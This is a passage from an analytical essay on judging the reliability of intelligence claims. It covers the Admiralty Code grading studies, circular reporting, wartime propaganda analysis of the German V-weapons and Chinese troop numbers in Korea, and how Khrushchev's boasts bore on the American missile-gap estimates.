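| 1 | 96 | 92 | 87 | 81 | 75 |
| 2 | 86 | 81 | 74 | 64 | 56 |
| 3 | 74 | 67 | 60 | 48 | 40 |
| 4 | 55 | 48 | 42 | 32 | 24 |
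| 5 | 38 | 31 | 25 | 19 | 14 |

The captains gave much more weight to the number, which grades the claim, than to the letter, which grades the source. Making the number one step worse lowered their estimate about as much as making the letter two steps worse. They thought a confirmed claim from an unreliable source (E1) was twice as likely to be true as an improbable claim from a completely reliable one (A5).

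Samet argues that the rule of independence is mistaken. If an analyst knows nothing about a claim except who made it, the source's record is the best available estimate of whether the claim is true. That seems right, but grading claims this way risks counting the same fact twice. Samet's captains put the chance of an attack at 73 percent when they saw only a B and at 81 percent when they saw B2. If the person who graded the report chose the 2 only because the source was a B, the second grade added no information and the estimate should have stayed at 73 percent.

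Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) tested whether people interpret a grade the same way twice. They showed 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts and 175 non-experts a series of grades, without any report attached. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how accurate, informative and trustworthy they would consider information with each grade, and how likely they would be to use it. Later in the session, they answered every question again except the one about trustworthiness.

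In most comparisons, both groups gave the letter and the number about equal weight. The main exception was trustworthiness, where the letter usually counted for more. Like Samet's captains, the analysts thought E1 more likely to be accurate than A5, but by a smaller margin. Kelly and colleagues suggest that the number may have mattered more in Samet's study because his captains were judging a concrete event.

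An earlier study by some of the same researchers had found that people were most consistent when the letter and number matched, as in A1 or E5. Kelly and colleagues instead found that analysts were most consistent on moderately mismatched grades such as A3 and least consistent on matching ones. A change in the scoring formula seems to explain much of the difference. Matching grades attract answers near 0 or 100, and the old formula overstated the consistency of such answers while the new one slightly understated it. The team then used the earlier data to compare the matching grade C3 with the mismatched grades A5 and E1, all of which attract middling answers. People were more consistent on C3 in both comparisons, but only the difference from E1 was statistically significant. It is therefore still unclear whether mismatched grades confuse readers.

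Professional experience appears to have made little difference. The analysts' answers followed much the same pattern as those of the non-experts, although only 13 percent of the non-experts had come across the scales before. Even among the analysts, only 62 percent said they were familiar with them.

Analysts may also fail to use a reliability grade once they have it. In one study, researchers gave analysts a few pieces of intelligence and graded each source on a two-level reliability scale. In a second study, which used more sources and a five-point scale, analysts were less likely to revise their judgements much. The researchers suggested that analysts fall back on mental shortcuts when they have a lot to read, but the finer scale could also be responsible. If volume is the cause, a warning that a ministry is unreliable will have less effect when an analyst has fifty other reports on the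 missile.

### Letters or percentages?

Irwin and Mandel argued in *Improving Information Evaluation for Intelligence Production* (2019) that codes like this one hide an analyst's subjective judgement instead of guiding it. They complained, among other things, that the criteria are imprecise, since "usually reliable" could mean right six times in ten or nine times in ten. Samet's results support them, as his captains' estimates ranged from 40 to 80 percent for both "fairly reliable" and "possibly true". Better instructions may not solve the problem. In a follow-up by Baker and Mace, officers on an intelligence course disagreed with their instructors' answer 15 percent of the time on the letter and 49 percent on the number, and a flow diagram that led them through the choice did not help.

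Irwin and Mandel want analysts to state a numerical probability that the information is accurate, and to revise it as they learn more. They also list questions for analysts to ask themselves. Samet had proposed something similar in 1975, a single figure that would combine the source's record with all the other evidence. He also thought F and 6 gave analysts an easy way out of difficult evaluations. With percentages, an agency could check its own work, because about 70 percent of the claims its analysts put at 70 percent should turn out to be true.

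The letters still have some advantages. Samet's captains disagreed about what percentage each grade meant but largely agreed on how the grades ranked. The average correlation between two captains' rankings was 0.89, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The ranking is enough if an analyst only has to decide which of two reports to read first. Percentages are useful only if officers assign them accurately, and Samet expected "formidable problems" in getting them to do so. A single figure of 40 percent also doesn't show whether the analyst distrusts the minister or finds the claim itself implausible. If a defector later reveals that the ministry faked its test results, an agency that kept the letters can find every report that relied on the ministry's reputation.

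An analyst can get these advantages without the whole code by keeping a reliability letter for each source and subject, and replacing the number from 1 to 6 with a percentage for each claim. Samet also wanted a running record of each source's reliability. About half of his captains said that any new scale should have both words and numbers.

Another proposal keeps categories but changes what they describe. In *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* (2024) and related work, Icard classes a source as honest, imprecise or dishonest and its claim as true, indeterminate or false. This separates a minister who lies about a missile from one whose engineers have misled him, whereas the Admiralty Code could grade both D5. But an analyst often can't tell whether a minister lied or was misled until long after the announcement.

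### When one claim looks like several

Circular reporting occurs when a single claim passes through several outlets and seems to gain a new source each time. Suppose the state news agency reports the minister's speech and a foreign newspaper picks up the story. A think tank then cites the newspaper when it adds the missile to its annual table of weapons in service. A rival's defence ministry copies the table into a public report. Finally, the minister tells parliament that even the country's enemies admit the missile is in service. An analyst who collects these five documents still has only one source, because they all trace back to the original speech.

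NATO's definition of a 1 guards against circular reporting by requiring the analyst to be certain that the claim comes from a different source. The definition of a 2 is a weaker safeguard because an analyst who can't guarantee independence may still call a claim "probably true" based on the quantity and quality of earlier reports, and circular reporting adds to the quantity. The minister's claim about service, rated 4 on the day of the speech, could therefore become a 2 without anyone having seen a missile at a base.

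Counting copies of one speech as independent reports can cause a large error. If the speech has a likelihood ratio of two, it raises even odds to two to one, or 67 percent. Five independent reports of the same strength would raise even odds to 32 to one, or 97 percent, but five copies of the speech should leave them at two to one.

The remedy is to trace each report back to the person who first made the claim. ODNI's rule about citing the most original source helps, and under its sourcing directive, analysts should also explain which of their sources are "meaningfully corroborative". Tracing is harder when the sources are secret, because two agencies that each conceal an informant's name may not realise they are relying on the same person.

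Reports can also be independent in one respect and not in another. Outside experts who estimated Iran's progress often worked from the same IAEA inspection reports. If two of them agreed on how many centrifuges Iran had installed, they were repeating one count, although that count was an independent check on Iran's own claims. They calculated separately what the machines could produce, so agreement on that was stronger evidence. Similarly, a website that lists an AI developer's benchmark score provides a check on it only if the website reruns the test.

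Sources who have never met can still get their information from the same person. Two engineers might defect from the same missile bureau in different years and tell different governments that one of its missiles is in service. If both heard it from the bureau's director, their agreement is good evidence that the director said so, but much weaker evidence that any unit has the missile.

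## Can propaganda reveal when a weapon will be ready?

The Admiralty Code helps an analyst decide how far to believe a claim. British and American analysts who followed German propaganda during the Second World War often asked a different question: why is this speaker saying this to this audience now? Even an exaggerated promise can reveal what the speaker expects, because a propagandist who expects a weapon next month has different reasons to talk about it than one who expects it in two years.

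The American analysts worked for the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which monitored German radio and newspapers. George (1956) reconstructed their reasoning in *Prediction of Political Action by Means of Propaganda Analysis*, written for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the US military. He could also compare some of their conclusions with German records discovered after the war.

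### From the words to the speaker's reasons

Some early analysts hoped to find one regular sign, such as a kind of broadcast that always came before an attack. George describes an indirect method. The analyst works out what the propagandist wants a statement to achieve, and then what the country's leaders must expect or intend for that aim to make sense. To test the explanation, the analyst imagines that one fact were different and asks whether the propagandist would still have made the statement.

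Suppose an enemy is bombing a country's cities, and its defence minister promises on the radio that a new missile will soon strike back. If the missile is three months away, the promise helps people hold out, and the minister might have a 60 percent chance of making it. The chance might be only 15 percent if the missile is two years away, because people would lose faith in the government long before it arrived. The likelihood ratio in favour of the earlier date is four. If the minister made the promise only in broadcasts to the enemy, the government would lose little by disappointing its audience, and the ratio would be closer to one.

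Sometimes the method gives no answer. The CIA's *Inferences Based on Soviet Propaganda* (1951), a study by the agency's broadcast analysts, considered whether constant Soviet talk of peace meant that Moscow wanted to avoid a war. A government that planned to start a war and one that sincerely feared an attack would both want to look innocent beforehand, so the talk of peace could have come from either.

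A lack of propaganda about a new missile is just as hard to interpret, and is weak evidence that no missile is coming. George distinguishes events that would shock a government's own people, such as the use of a weapon that offends their morals, from events they would welcome, such as the use of a powerful weapon that does not offend them. Leaders have a reason to prepare the public for a shock, but they can save good news as a surprise. They also have a reason to say little if they doubt that the weapon will work.

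### The promise of retaliation

In the spring of 1943, German leaders could not stop British bombers from destroying German cities, and promised retaliation instead. In *Nazi Domestic Propaganda and Popular Response, 1943-45*, Kirwin (1979) followed these promises through speeches, instructions to the press and secret police reports on the public mood. The leaders were counting on new long-range weapons from the research station at Peenemünde and expected them to be ready by the end of 1943. The first to be used was the V-1, a small pilotless aircraft packed with explosives, followed by the V-2, a rocket.

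British analysts tried to work out from the propaganda what Germany had and when it expected to use it. CIA's *Propaganda Analysis, by Alexander L. George*, a review of George's 1959 book on the wartime analysts, describes their reasoning:

1. They assumed that German propaganda would not deliberately mislead the German people about an increase in German power. The promises therefore meant that a new weapon of some kind existed.
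2. They assumed that Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, would not promise retaliation too long before he could deliver it, because disappointment would damage morale. They allowed him three months at most.
3. They combined this limit with changes in the propaganda to infer when German leaders expected to be ready. The window seems to have opened in mid-January 1944.

The first V-1s landed in the London area on 13 June 1944, about five months after that.

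The three-month limit is useful only if the analyst knows which promise to count from. Here is what it would give for four of the statements Kirwin quotes.

| Date of statement | What German propaganda promised | Latest attack under the three-month limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 1943 | Germany was working on the possibility of paying Britain back | July 1943 |
| June 1943 | The hour of retribution would come "one day" | September 1943 |
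| Late October 1943 | The day was drawing "slowly but surely nearer" | Late January 1944 |
| 5 December 1943 | The date no longer depended on technical completion | Early March 1944 |

All four dates are too early. The first two statements are so vague that a careful analyst would probably not have started counting from them, but the analyst would still have to judge when a vague hope had become a promise. "Retaliation" was also a poorly defined milestone, because it could mean the V-1, the V-2 or something else, and rumours in Germany included huge guns and even atom bombs.

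### Why the attack came late

British bombing explains part of the delay. George cites Goebbels's diary for 10 September 1943, where Goebbels wrote that Hitler had told him raids on Peenemünde and on V-1 launching sites had set preparations back by four to eight weeks. Counted from the end of 1943, eight weeks accounts for the delay only until late February, which leaves about three and a half months to explain. From December, Allied aircraft bombed the launching sites in northern France so heavily that the Germans had to build simpler ones. Faults in the V-1 had also held up production.

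The British window was therefore a poor forecast of the attack, but it may have been a good estimate of when German leaders expected it. Kirwin's evidence supports this, because the propaganda seems to have followed the propagandists' expectations quite well. In early July 1943, when they had learned that operations could not begin for a considerable time, they ordered newspapers to drop the subject except when reporting ministers' speeches. The promises returned in the autumn and became most confident in December, when, Kirwin thinks, the propagandists themselves mistakenly believed the attack was near.

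The same evidence gives less support to the assumption that German propaganda would not mislead Germans about German strength. Early in 1944 the Luftwaffe, the German air force, resumed ordinary bombing of London, partly to reassure the German public. The German high command claimed that 750 bombers had reached their target on two nights in January. According to British accounts, 27 reached London on the first night and 15 on the second. Another report described Hull harbour as burning after a raid in which no bomb had fallen on the city.

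I think the British assumption holds only for claims that the audience will be able to check, because a propagandist has no reason to be careful about others. Germans could not go to Hull to look, so a lie about it was fairly safe, at least for a while. But they could easily tell that Allied bombers were still coming every week and that the promised blow had not stopped them.

The long delay also misled people in the opposite direction. According to a note in George's article, some senior Allied officers began to suspect the launching sites in France were a giant hoax, meant to draw bombers away from more important targets. On 6 June 1944 the security service in Frankfurt reported that many Germans took the lack of retaliation as a silent admission that Germany would never be able to retaliate. The first V-1s landed a week later. A missed date should lower the estimated odds that a weapon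 exists, but by less when the weapon is supported by independent evidence and the delay has a known cause.

### What the British knew besides the propaganda

American analysts did less well than the British with the V-weapon propaganda, according to the CIA's review. Its clearest explanation of an American failure comes from a different case, about where the Germans in 1942 expected the Allies to land. Unlike the British, the Americans had not been told to look for signs of German concern about North Africa, so they kept looking for German views on a landing across the Channel or in northern Europe.

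Something similar may have happened with the V-weapons, because the British government already had good evidence from other sources. *Miracle Weapons*, an Air Scientific Intelligence report of 26 June 1943, described a rocket about 38 feet long under development at Peenemünde, using evidence from secret agents, prisoners of war and aerial photographs. If the British propaganda analysts knew of this work, they had a much better idea of what to look for.

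The report also contained engineering evidence that propaganda could not supply. It identified controlling the rocket in flight as the main technical problem and judged that German engineers would probably prefer to wait until at least 1944, although Hitler was said to be demanding an attack within months. The rocket, the V-2, first hit London in September 1944. The engineering evidence was a better guide to the date than the leaders' hopes, and it was available months before the most confident propaganda. However, it concerned the V-2, so it was no direct guide to the date of the V-1.

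### How often were the wartime analysts right?

George's book compares the analysts' reasoning with the historical record in twenty case studies and scores the accuracy of the FCC's inferences where possible. Few intelligence methods get such a check. But the score covers only the inferences that could be checked, so it is not the method's overall success rate.

Suppose analysts made 100 inferences, and later records settled 60 of them, showing that 48 were right. The analysts would score 80 percent on the settled cases, but their true rate across all 100 could be anywhere from 48 percent, if the other 40 were all wrong, to 88 percent, if they were all right. George wrote in 1956 that he had selected cases for which historical materials allowed some verification. A formal decision, such as an order to attack, is more likely to leave such material than a mood or a private doubt, and inferences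 about formal decisions may be easier or harder to get right.

A high score can also reflect easy questions. If Germany launched no major offensive in nine months out of ten, an analyst who predicted "no offensive" every month would be right 90 percent of the time without listening to any broadcasts. The analysts' score means more on questions where other intelligence was wrong. In late May 1943, for example, an appraisal from Washington predicted that Germany would attack in Russia on a "monstrous" scale. Hitler's orders and Goebbels's diary show that Germany planned limited attacks, and the offensive that followed at Kursk in July was much smaller than those of the previous two summers.

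The checks varied in quality. German broadcasts to Brazil changed in tone and content before German submarines sank five Brazilian ships in August 1942. George found that Hitler had authorised the attack in advance, but found no direct evidence that the broadcasts had changed because of it.

He cautiously concluded that the method could be an objective tool for certain kinds of inference and that analysts could improve its techniques.

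### Chinese troops in Korea, 1950

In October 1950 Chinese troops secretly entered the Korean War. American intelligence knew by the start of November that some were there but badly underestimated how many. *Propanal* (Terrazas, 2021), a history of American propaganda analysis, reports that the government's broadcast analysts inferred from an unusual Chinese propaganda campaign alone that the force numbered at least 100,000, and possibly several times that, while other intelligence organisations were reporting 18,000 "volunteers".

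The analysts presumably reasoned that the Chinese government would not alarm its own people on such a scale for a small expedition. Other estimates were lower at first. A CIA daily summary of 6 November, reproduced by ibiblio (1950), put the number of Chinese troops in action at 35,000. Two days later, CIA's *Chinese Communist Intervention in Korea* (1950) put the number in North Korea at 30,000 to 40,000. By 16 November, according to Korean War Online, General MacArthur's intelligence staff thought that China had probably sent twelve divisions, or about 120,000 men at 10,000 per division.

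Later evidence favours the propaganda analysts. Vanderpool, in *COMINT and the PRC Intervention in the Korean War*, writes that four Chinese armies attacked on 25 October. A Chinese army usually had three divisions, so four armies also suggests about 120,000 men. Historians generally put the number of Chinese troops in Korea by late November at around 300,000.

This was an impressive result, because the analysts made their estimate at the time and it contradicted the other reports. But "at least 100,000" is a minimum, which is easier to get right than a range. It is also a single case, which people remembered because it succeeded. The question was also easier than predicting when a weapon will be ready, because Chinese leaders knew how many soldiers they had sent, whereas German leaders in 1943 did not know when their engineers would finish.

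Some of the claimed successes are weaker still, because analysts identified them only after the event. The CIA's 1951 study argued that analysts could have used propaganda to predict the Soviet bloc's 1948 break with Yugoslavia. It acknowledged that Soviet broadcasts gave no intelligible reason for the Berlin blockade before it began, and that the North Korean invasion came during a Soviet peace campaign. An attacker who wants surprise may forgo preparatory propaganda.

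Officials disagreed about how much propaganda analysis could show. In 1954 the CIA's Office of Current Intelligence wanted propaganda analysts to describe only the content and direction of propaganda. Terrazas reports that it called wider conclusions "dangerous" and "hazardous", and thought the work useful only for certain problems and alongside other analysis. Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's Office of National Estimates, wanted propaganda analysis to be a continuing part of intelligence work. A RAND study recommended keeping propaganda analysts separate from political analysts so that they would provide independent evidence.

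The Office of Current Intelligence was right that an inference from propaganda should not stand alone, as the V-weapon dates show. But propaganda analysts should write down their own estimate before they see anyone else's. Otherwise, in November 1950, they might have lowered their estimate to 18,000.

### When propaganda is worth reading for dates

The method works best when one office controls what everyone says. In July 1943 German newspapers stopped discussing retaliation because they were ordered to, so the change revealed something about the leaders' plans. In September party speakers were told not to name a date. If ministers, generals and editors had been free to speak for themselves, a change in wording might have shown only that a different person was talking.

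The speaker also needs an audience at home that will remember the promise and can punish the government for breaking it. German leaders knew from their own reports that they faced such an audience. One report warned at the beginning of July 1943 that trust in the leadership would fall to "zero point" if retaliation did not come that year. Boasts to foreigners carry less risk of punishment at home, which matters for the claims about Soviet missiles that American analysts examined in 1959.

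Finally, the analyst needs a long record of earlier statements. The silence of July 1943 was informative because promises had been frequent before it. During the Korean War, US Army analysts tried to chart the themes of enemy leaflets but gave up because too few leaflets reached them. When a new government first announces a missile, the analyst has no earlier pattern to compare the announcement with, even if the government tightly controls its press.

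Even a long record of propaganda can mislead an analyst who ignores other changes. Heavier bombing in 1943 pushed German propagandists to talk about retaliation whether or not the weapons were closer to completion. An analyst should therefore compare what they said in months when the bombing was about equally heavy. If their promises became more confident while the bombing stayed the same, the leaders' expectations are more likely to have changed.

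## How far did Soviet boasts mislead American missile estimates?

In the late 1950s many American officials and politicians feared a missile gap, a Soviet lead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). In fact the United States was ahead by 1961 and probably as early as 1959, according to *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, an overview by Bird and Bird that the CIA published with its declassified records. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted about his missiles throughout these years, but the records suggest that American analysts would have overestimated the Soviet force even if he had kept quiet.

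### From a test flight to a production line

The first Soviet claim was true. In late August, the official news agency TASS's *Announcement of Soviet ICBM Test* (1957) reported that a multi-stage rocket had flown a huge distance and landed in a specified region. TASS added that rockets could now reach any part of the globe, but claimed nothing about production or deployment. The Soviet Union had reached the "shown once" stage. American analysts had their own evidence from U-2 spy planes, one of which had photographed the launch site from a distance three weeks before the announcement. Another flew directly over the site two days after it.

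Over the next eighteen months Khrushchev's claims moved on to production. The CIA's Foreign Broadcast Information Service collected his statements in *Soviet Propaganda Treatment of the USSR's Strategic Rocket Capability* (1959). In November 1957 he said that the Soviet Union had been the first to "produce" an ICBM, which could mean a single missile. A year later he said that production had been "successfully set up". On 27 January 1959 he told a Communist Party congress that the country had organised "serial production", and on 5 February he insisted that this was no idle boast. By 13 February the claim was that it had "mastered" serial production, which most listeners would take to mean that it had produced missiles in quantity.

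Translation also made the claim sound stronger. Official Soviet translators first rendered *seriinoye* as "serial" and then switched to "volume". American intelligence officers later quoted Khrushchev's February statement as "mass production". A Soviet engineer visiting the United States told the New York Times that serial production came between making prototypes and mass production. In January, the New Zealand newspaper item *Production Of Rockets* (Press, 1959) had reported only that Khrushchev said production had started.

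Khrushchev's claim of series production can be read even more weakly. A CIA paper (1960) defined series production as starting with the completion of the first missile, with some of the missiles going to testing and training. Khrushchev may well have been telling the truth by that standard, since the Soviet Union was firing one or two ICBMs a month in 1959 and must have been building them. But a listener who inferred that hundreds were on their way to military units would have been badly wrong.

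### What the CIA did with the claim

*Closing the Missile Gap*, an internal CIA history by Parkinson and Potter, describes how the agency handled the boasts. In February or March 1959 Roland Inlow, who ran the branch that studied Soviet guided missiles, asked the propaganda analysts to examine them. The analysts, who reported in April, closely compared the verbs Khrushchev had used and thought the changes in wording suggested progress to higher stages of production.

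Their report did not discuss why Khrushchev was making the claim that winter, although wartime propaganda analysts had usually started from that question. He had given the Western powers six months to accept his terms for a German peace treaty and was pressing them over Berlin. He wanted to look strong whether or not a factory was turning out missiles, so the likelihood ratio of his claim was probably not far above one.

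In June, Inlow and his colleague Edward Proctor wrote a paper on the propaganda analysts' findings for Robert Amory, the CIA's deputy director for intelligence. They accepted as fact that the Soviet Union had begun mass production. The same month, the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, approved a public statement for a senator to release. *Soviet ICBM Program* (Amory 1959) records that the statement described the Soviet programme as having been well behind schedule but "markedly stepped up" in the previous few months.

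The CIA then got a better measure of Soviet progress by counting flight tests. In August 1959 Dulles convened a panel of eight missile experts from industry, research and the armed forces, under Laurence Hyland of Hughes Aircraft. The Soviet Union had carried out 10 tests by November 1958, and the panel had then expected the total to reach 30 to 40 by the following July. By late August 1959 it had reached only 25. The panel concluded that the Soviets were working at a deliberate pace. Two years earlier, American agencies had thought they might be on a "crash" programme, one that takes priority over almost everything else.

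The count of ICBM test flights was better evidence than Khrushchev's speeches because tests are hard to hide and boasts could not inflate the count. But it revealed little about factories or launch sites. In the report that Dulles sent to the president with *Memorandum From Allen Dulles to Eisenhower*, the panel judged a first force of about ten missiles to be "at least imminent". It acknowledged in a footnote that no evidence supported or contradicted the ten already existing. The panel also had no positive evidence of an ICBM factory or an operational site. It found this alarming rather than reassuring, because the United States also lacked such evidence for shorter-range Soviet missiles that it believed had been in service for years.

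By November the intelligence agencies were less confident than they had been in the June paper. In CIA's *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles* (1959), they wrote that they did not know whether series production had begun, only that there had been ample time for it. They were more confident again in an update the next year, reproduced in the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*. They now believed that production was under way because the tests had started in 1957, had mostly succeeded and had become more frequent. They wrote that this evidence lent credibility to Khrushchev's claim, so by 1960 the claim itself was adding little to their estimate.

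### The forecasts and the later count

The most important forecast of the period was the United States Intelligence Board's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (NIE 11-8-59), approved in February 1960. National Intelligence Estimates are joint judgements by the US intelligence agencies, but the Air Force's intelligence chief dissented from this one and gave his own figures. The table compares both forecasts of Soviet ICBMs on launchers with the actual number of launchers, which American analysts worked out later in the 1960s. The last two columns divide each forecast by the actual number.

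| Date | Joint forecast | Air Force forecast | Actual | Joint ratio | Air Force ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mid-1960 | 35 | 35 | 4 | 9 | 9 |
| Mid-1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 4 | 35–50 | 46 |
| Mid-1962 | 250–350 | 385 | 38 | 7–9 | 10 |
| Mid-1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 91 | 4–5 | 7 |

The ratios for mid-1961 make the error in dates look worse than it was. When a force stays tiny and then grows quickly, expecting the growth too soon produces very large ratios. The agencies forecast 35 launchers for mid-1960, and the Soviet Union passed that number around mid-1962, two years late. It had 91 in mid-1963, about two and a half years after the joint forecast would have reached that number (around the end of 1960, assuming steady growth between the forecast dates).

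The agencies were nearly right about when Soviet ICBMs would come into use but badly wrong about how many would follow. For planning purposes, they assumed that the Soviet Union had about ten operational ICBMs by 1 January 1960, while the Navy's intelligence chief preferred a date no earlier than mid-1960. The Soviet Union had four launchers by mid-1960.

Even the two-year figure understates the forecasts' error in one respect. The forecasts assumed that the Soviets would widely deploy the SS-6, the missile they had tested in 1957. The Soviets deployed it at only one operational location, and most of the launchers that appeared in 1962 and 1963 were for newer missiles.

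### Why the forecasts were too high

Parkinson and Potter think the main flaw in NIE 11-8-59 was that the agencies did not know the Soviet Union had decided to limit deployment of the SS-6. The rocket worked well and became the main launcher for the Soviet space programme, but it was awkward as a weapon because it needed enormous support facilities and its super-cold fuel could not stay in the missile for long. American analysts saw the Soviets continue to test it and reasonably expected them to deploy it. They could have made this mistake without Khrushchev's boasts, because they based it on flights they had tracked themselves.

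The timing also counts against the boasts as the main cause of the American estimates. In December 1957, more than a year before Khrushchev claimed serial production, a special estimate suggested that the Soviet programme might be a crash effort and discussed a force of 500 missiles. During 1959, as his claims became stronger, the agencies dropped the idea of a crash programme. If they had relied mainly on his claims, they should have become more convinced of it.

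The conclusions of NIE 11-8-59 don't mention Khrushchev either. The agencies estimated how many missiles Soviet planners would want in order to destroy American air bases and missile sites. They also tied the low end of the range to the output of one factory and the high end to two. But nobody had identified an ICBM factory. As late as April 1960, CIA analysts could name only two cities as the most likely locations, and wrote that their conclusions about production depended on "indirect and frequently ambiguous information". Khrushchev's claim could have distorted the estimate by making it easier to assume that at least one factory was running at full speed.

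Khrushchev's boasts probably had more effect on Congress and the press than on the estimates. Bird and Bird write that journalists and politicians exaggerated and distorted Soviet statements, and that people leaked selected intelligence judgements to embarrass the Eisenhower administration. In 1959 Defense Secretary Neil McElroy told senators that the Soviets could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. A year later his successor, Thomas Gates, said there was no gap, because the agencies now estimated what the Soviets intended to build rather than what they could build. Senators suspected that the administration had changed the basis of the estimates to make the threat disappear. Dulles told them that new evidence had also played a part, and the panel's test count supports him, but they gave him a hostile hearing.

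Photographs could have settled the argument, but there were too few of them. U-2 aircraft had covered the test ranges but not most of the areas where the Soviets might deploy missiles. President Eisenhower had also stopped the flights for sixteen months at the height of the controversy, because he worried about Soviet protests and hoped for an arms agreement. The gaps in coverage let each side explain the lack of evidence differently. Inlow took advice from American missile contractors and calculated that a force of 500 ICBMs would need numerous factories and up to 500,000 construction workers. He could find no sign of activity on that scale. The Air Force replied that American intelligence was missing the activity.

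In the spring of 1960 a working group reviewed about 95 places where the Soviets might have been building launch sites, after the Air Force reluctantly handed over its list of suspected sites. The group confirmed only one, the already known test range. It rated none of the others as probable, four as possible and twelve as undetermined, and judged the rest doubtful or ruled them out. On 1 May the Soviets shot down a U-2 whose route would have taken it over two of the most suspicious places, Plesetsk and Yur'ya, and U-2 flights over the Soviet Union stopped for good.

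The next joint estimate, in August 1960, carried 36 dissenting footnotes. The Air Force forecast 700 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1963, the CIA's director favoured 400, and the Army and Navy favoured 200. This order matches what each service stood to gain, because a large Soviet missile force was an argument for a larger Air Force budget. Bird and Bird list biased analysis among the causes of the gap and single out the Air Force. The CIA opposed the Air Force in this dispute, so its histories are not neutral sources on who was to blame, but the later count supports them on this point.

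Service interests explain the agencies' disagreements better than they explain the error all the agencies shared. In NIE 11-8-59, the agencies' forecasts for mid-1961 ranged from 140 to 200 launchers. They differed by at most 60, but even the lowest, from the Army and Navy, was 136 too high. For mid-1963, the disagreement was larger than the shared error. By August 1960 the forecasts for that date differed by 500 missiles, while the lowest exceeded the actual number of launchers by 109. Institutional bias could affect forecasts for distant years more because there was less evidence about them.

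Bird and Bird also list Soviet secrecy, thin intelligence collection, deceptive announcements and the real success of the tests as causes, without ranking them. The launcher figures suggest that the unknown decision about the SS-6 did most to inflate the forecast for 1961. Secrecy and the lack of photographs kept anyone from correcting the forecast. Khrushchev's boasts made a wrong assumption easier to believe but do not seem to have created it.

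### Did Soviet leaders mean to deceive?

A boast can be part of a deliberate deception even if it has little effect on the professionals. In *Strategic Power and Soviet Foreign Policy*, Horelick and Rush (1965) argued that Soviet leaders had tried to deceive the West to gain politically from their strategic weapons. They compared what those leaders threatened to do with what they could actually do.

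*Soviet Strategic Deception, 1955-1981* (Mihalka, 1982) compared Soviet claims with the forces that existed, and found that Soviet leaders exaggerated their strength when they were weak and claimed only parity when they were strong. In November 1959, for example, Khrushchev said that his country had stockpiled enough rockets and warheads to wipe all its probable opponents off the face of the earth, but about seven months later it had only four ICBM launchers. Mihalka argued that an isolated boast is weak evidence of deception because it may come from pride in a new technology, but that a claim repeated for years without the matching capability suggests deception.

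Some writers have defended such statements by pointing to the shorter-range missiles that the Soviet Union was deploying against Europe. Mihalka replies that Soviet leaders kept stressing intercontinental rockets. However, he takes many of his quotations from Horelick and Rush, so the agreement between the two studies is weaker support than if he had collected the statements independently.

His earliest example is an air show in July 1955, where Western visitors watched 29 heavy bombers fly past in three groups. Later estimates put the number in operation at about ten. The display strengthened American fears of a "bomber gap", a supposed Soviet lead in long-range bombers that also proved imaginary. The visitors saw the bomber fly, which was good evidence for the "shown once" stage but poor evidence of how many the air force had. When an American general visited a year later, the Soviets flew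 only seven heavy bombers and seemed anxious to lower American estimates, perhaps to keep the United States from building more bombers in response.

Mihalka acknowledges that there is little direct evidence of a deception programme behind Soviet claims about strategic weapons. Soviet military writers recommended dummy installations, yet the Soviets do not seem to have built dummy ICBMs to support Khrushchev's claims. Khrushchev was also sometimes more restrained in private. A CIA study quotes him telling an American visitor in the autumn of 1958 that his country had kept up in the arms race and was ahead "in some ways". That December, however, he told Senator Hubert Humphrey that a Soviet ICBM had a range of 14,000 kilometres, a figure that Soviet media never published.

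The best direct evidence came from Oleg Penkovskiy, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence who spied for the United States and Britain. In spring 1961 he told his case officers that the missile gap was a hoax and that Khrushchev wanted to give the impression of a tremendous ICBM force when there was practically none. Penkovskiy was well placed to know, and he supplied thousands of pages of secret documents. Together with Mihalka's comparison, his testimony makes it likely that Khrushchev meant to mislead. His testimony alone was not enough to settle how many missiles there were, because he was one man reporting on a very large country.

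### How satellite photographs settled the matter

In August 1960 an American Corona satellite returned its first film of the Soviet Union. The film held more usable photographs of the country than all 24 U-2 flights had produced, although the pictures were less sharp. American analysts now had a chance of proving that the Soviets had no large missile force.

Analysts could rule out a large force with photographs of only part of the country. Suppose satellites had clearly photographed 40 percent of the area where the Soviets could put launch sites, and analysts would recognise any site they saw. If ten sites were scattered at random, the chance that all of them lay in the unseen 60 percent would be 0.6 to the power of ten, or about 0.6 percent. With only two sites, the chance of missing both would be 36 percent. Finding nothing would therefore be strong evidence against ten sites but weak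 evidence against two.

The first satellite pictures did not settle how many launchers the Soviets had. A satellite photographed the suspected site at Plesetsk in December 1960, but in June 1961 the agencies still could not tell whether they saw so few sites because coverage was poor or because the Soviets had built so few. Most agencies estimated 50 to 100 launchers, though the Army and Navy now said "a few". This uncertainty contradicts Mihalka's remark that the Eisenhower administration already knew from U-2 flights that the Soviets had decided against a large SS-6 force.

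Analysts had another reason to doubt that the SS-6 would appear in large numbers. In October 1960 Moscow Radio reported that Marshal Nedelin, the commander of the Soviet missile forces, had died in an air crash. American analysts noticed unusual flights to the ICBM test range around that date, followed by three months without a launch. They eventually worked out that a different ICBM had exploded there. Launches in February and March 1961 confirmed that the Soviets were testing a new missile, the SS-7. It used storable fuel and needed far less support than the SS-6, so the Soviets had less reason to build hundreds of the older missile.

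Sharper satellite photographs from June and July 1961 showed two ICBM complexes. Coverage that summer also showed that many suspected sites were something else, or that construction had barely begun. Hyland's panel met again in September and concluded that the Soviets had no more than 25 operational launch pads. On 21 September the agencies lowered their joint estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers and predicted no marked increase in the next few months. They had earlier forecast 140 to 200 for that summer. Even the low end of the new range was two and a half times the four launchers that analysts later counted for mid-1961.

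## How often have other weapons claims proved true, and how late?

Khrushchev told the truth about his first missile test, but his claims about production misled anyone who took them to mean hundreds of missiles. Other governments' claims about their own weapons can show whether that pattern is common. For seven of these claims, the table gives the lag from the statement to the first independent confirmation. The lag is negative if the confirmation came first.

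| Date | Claim | Stage claimed | First independent confirmation | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
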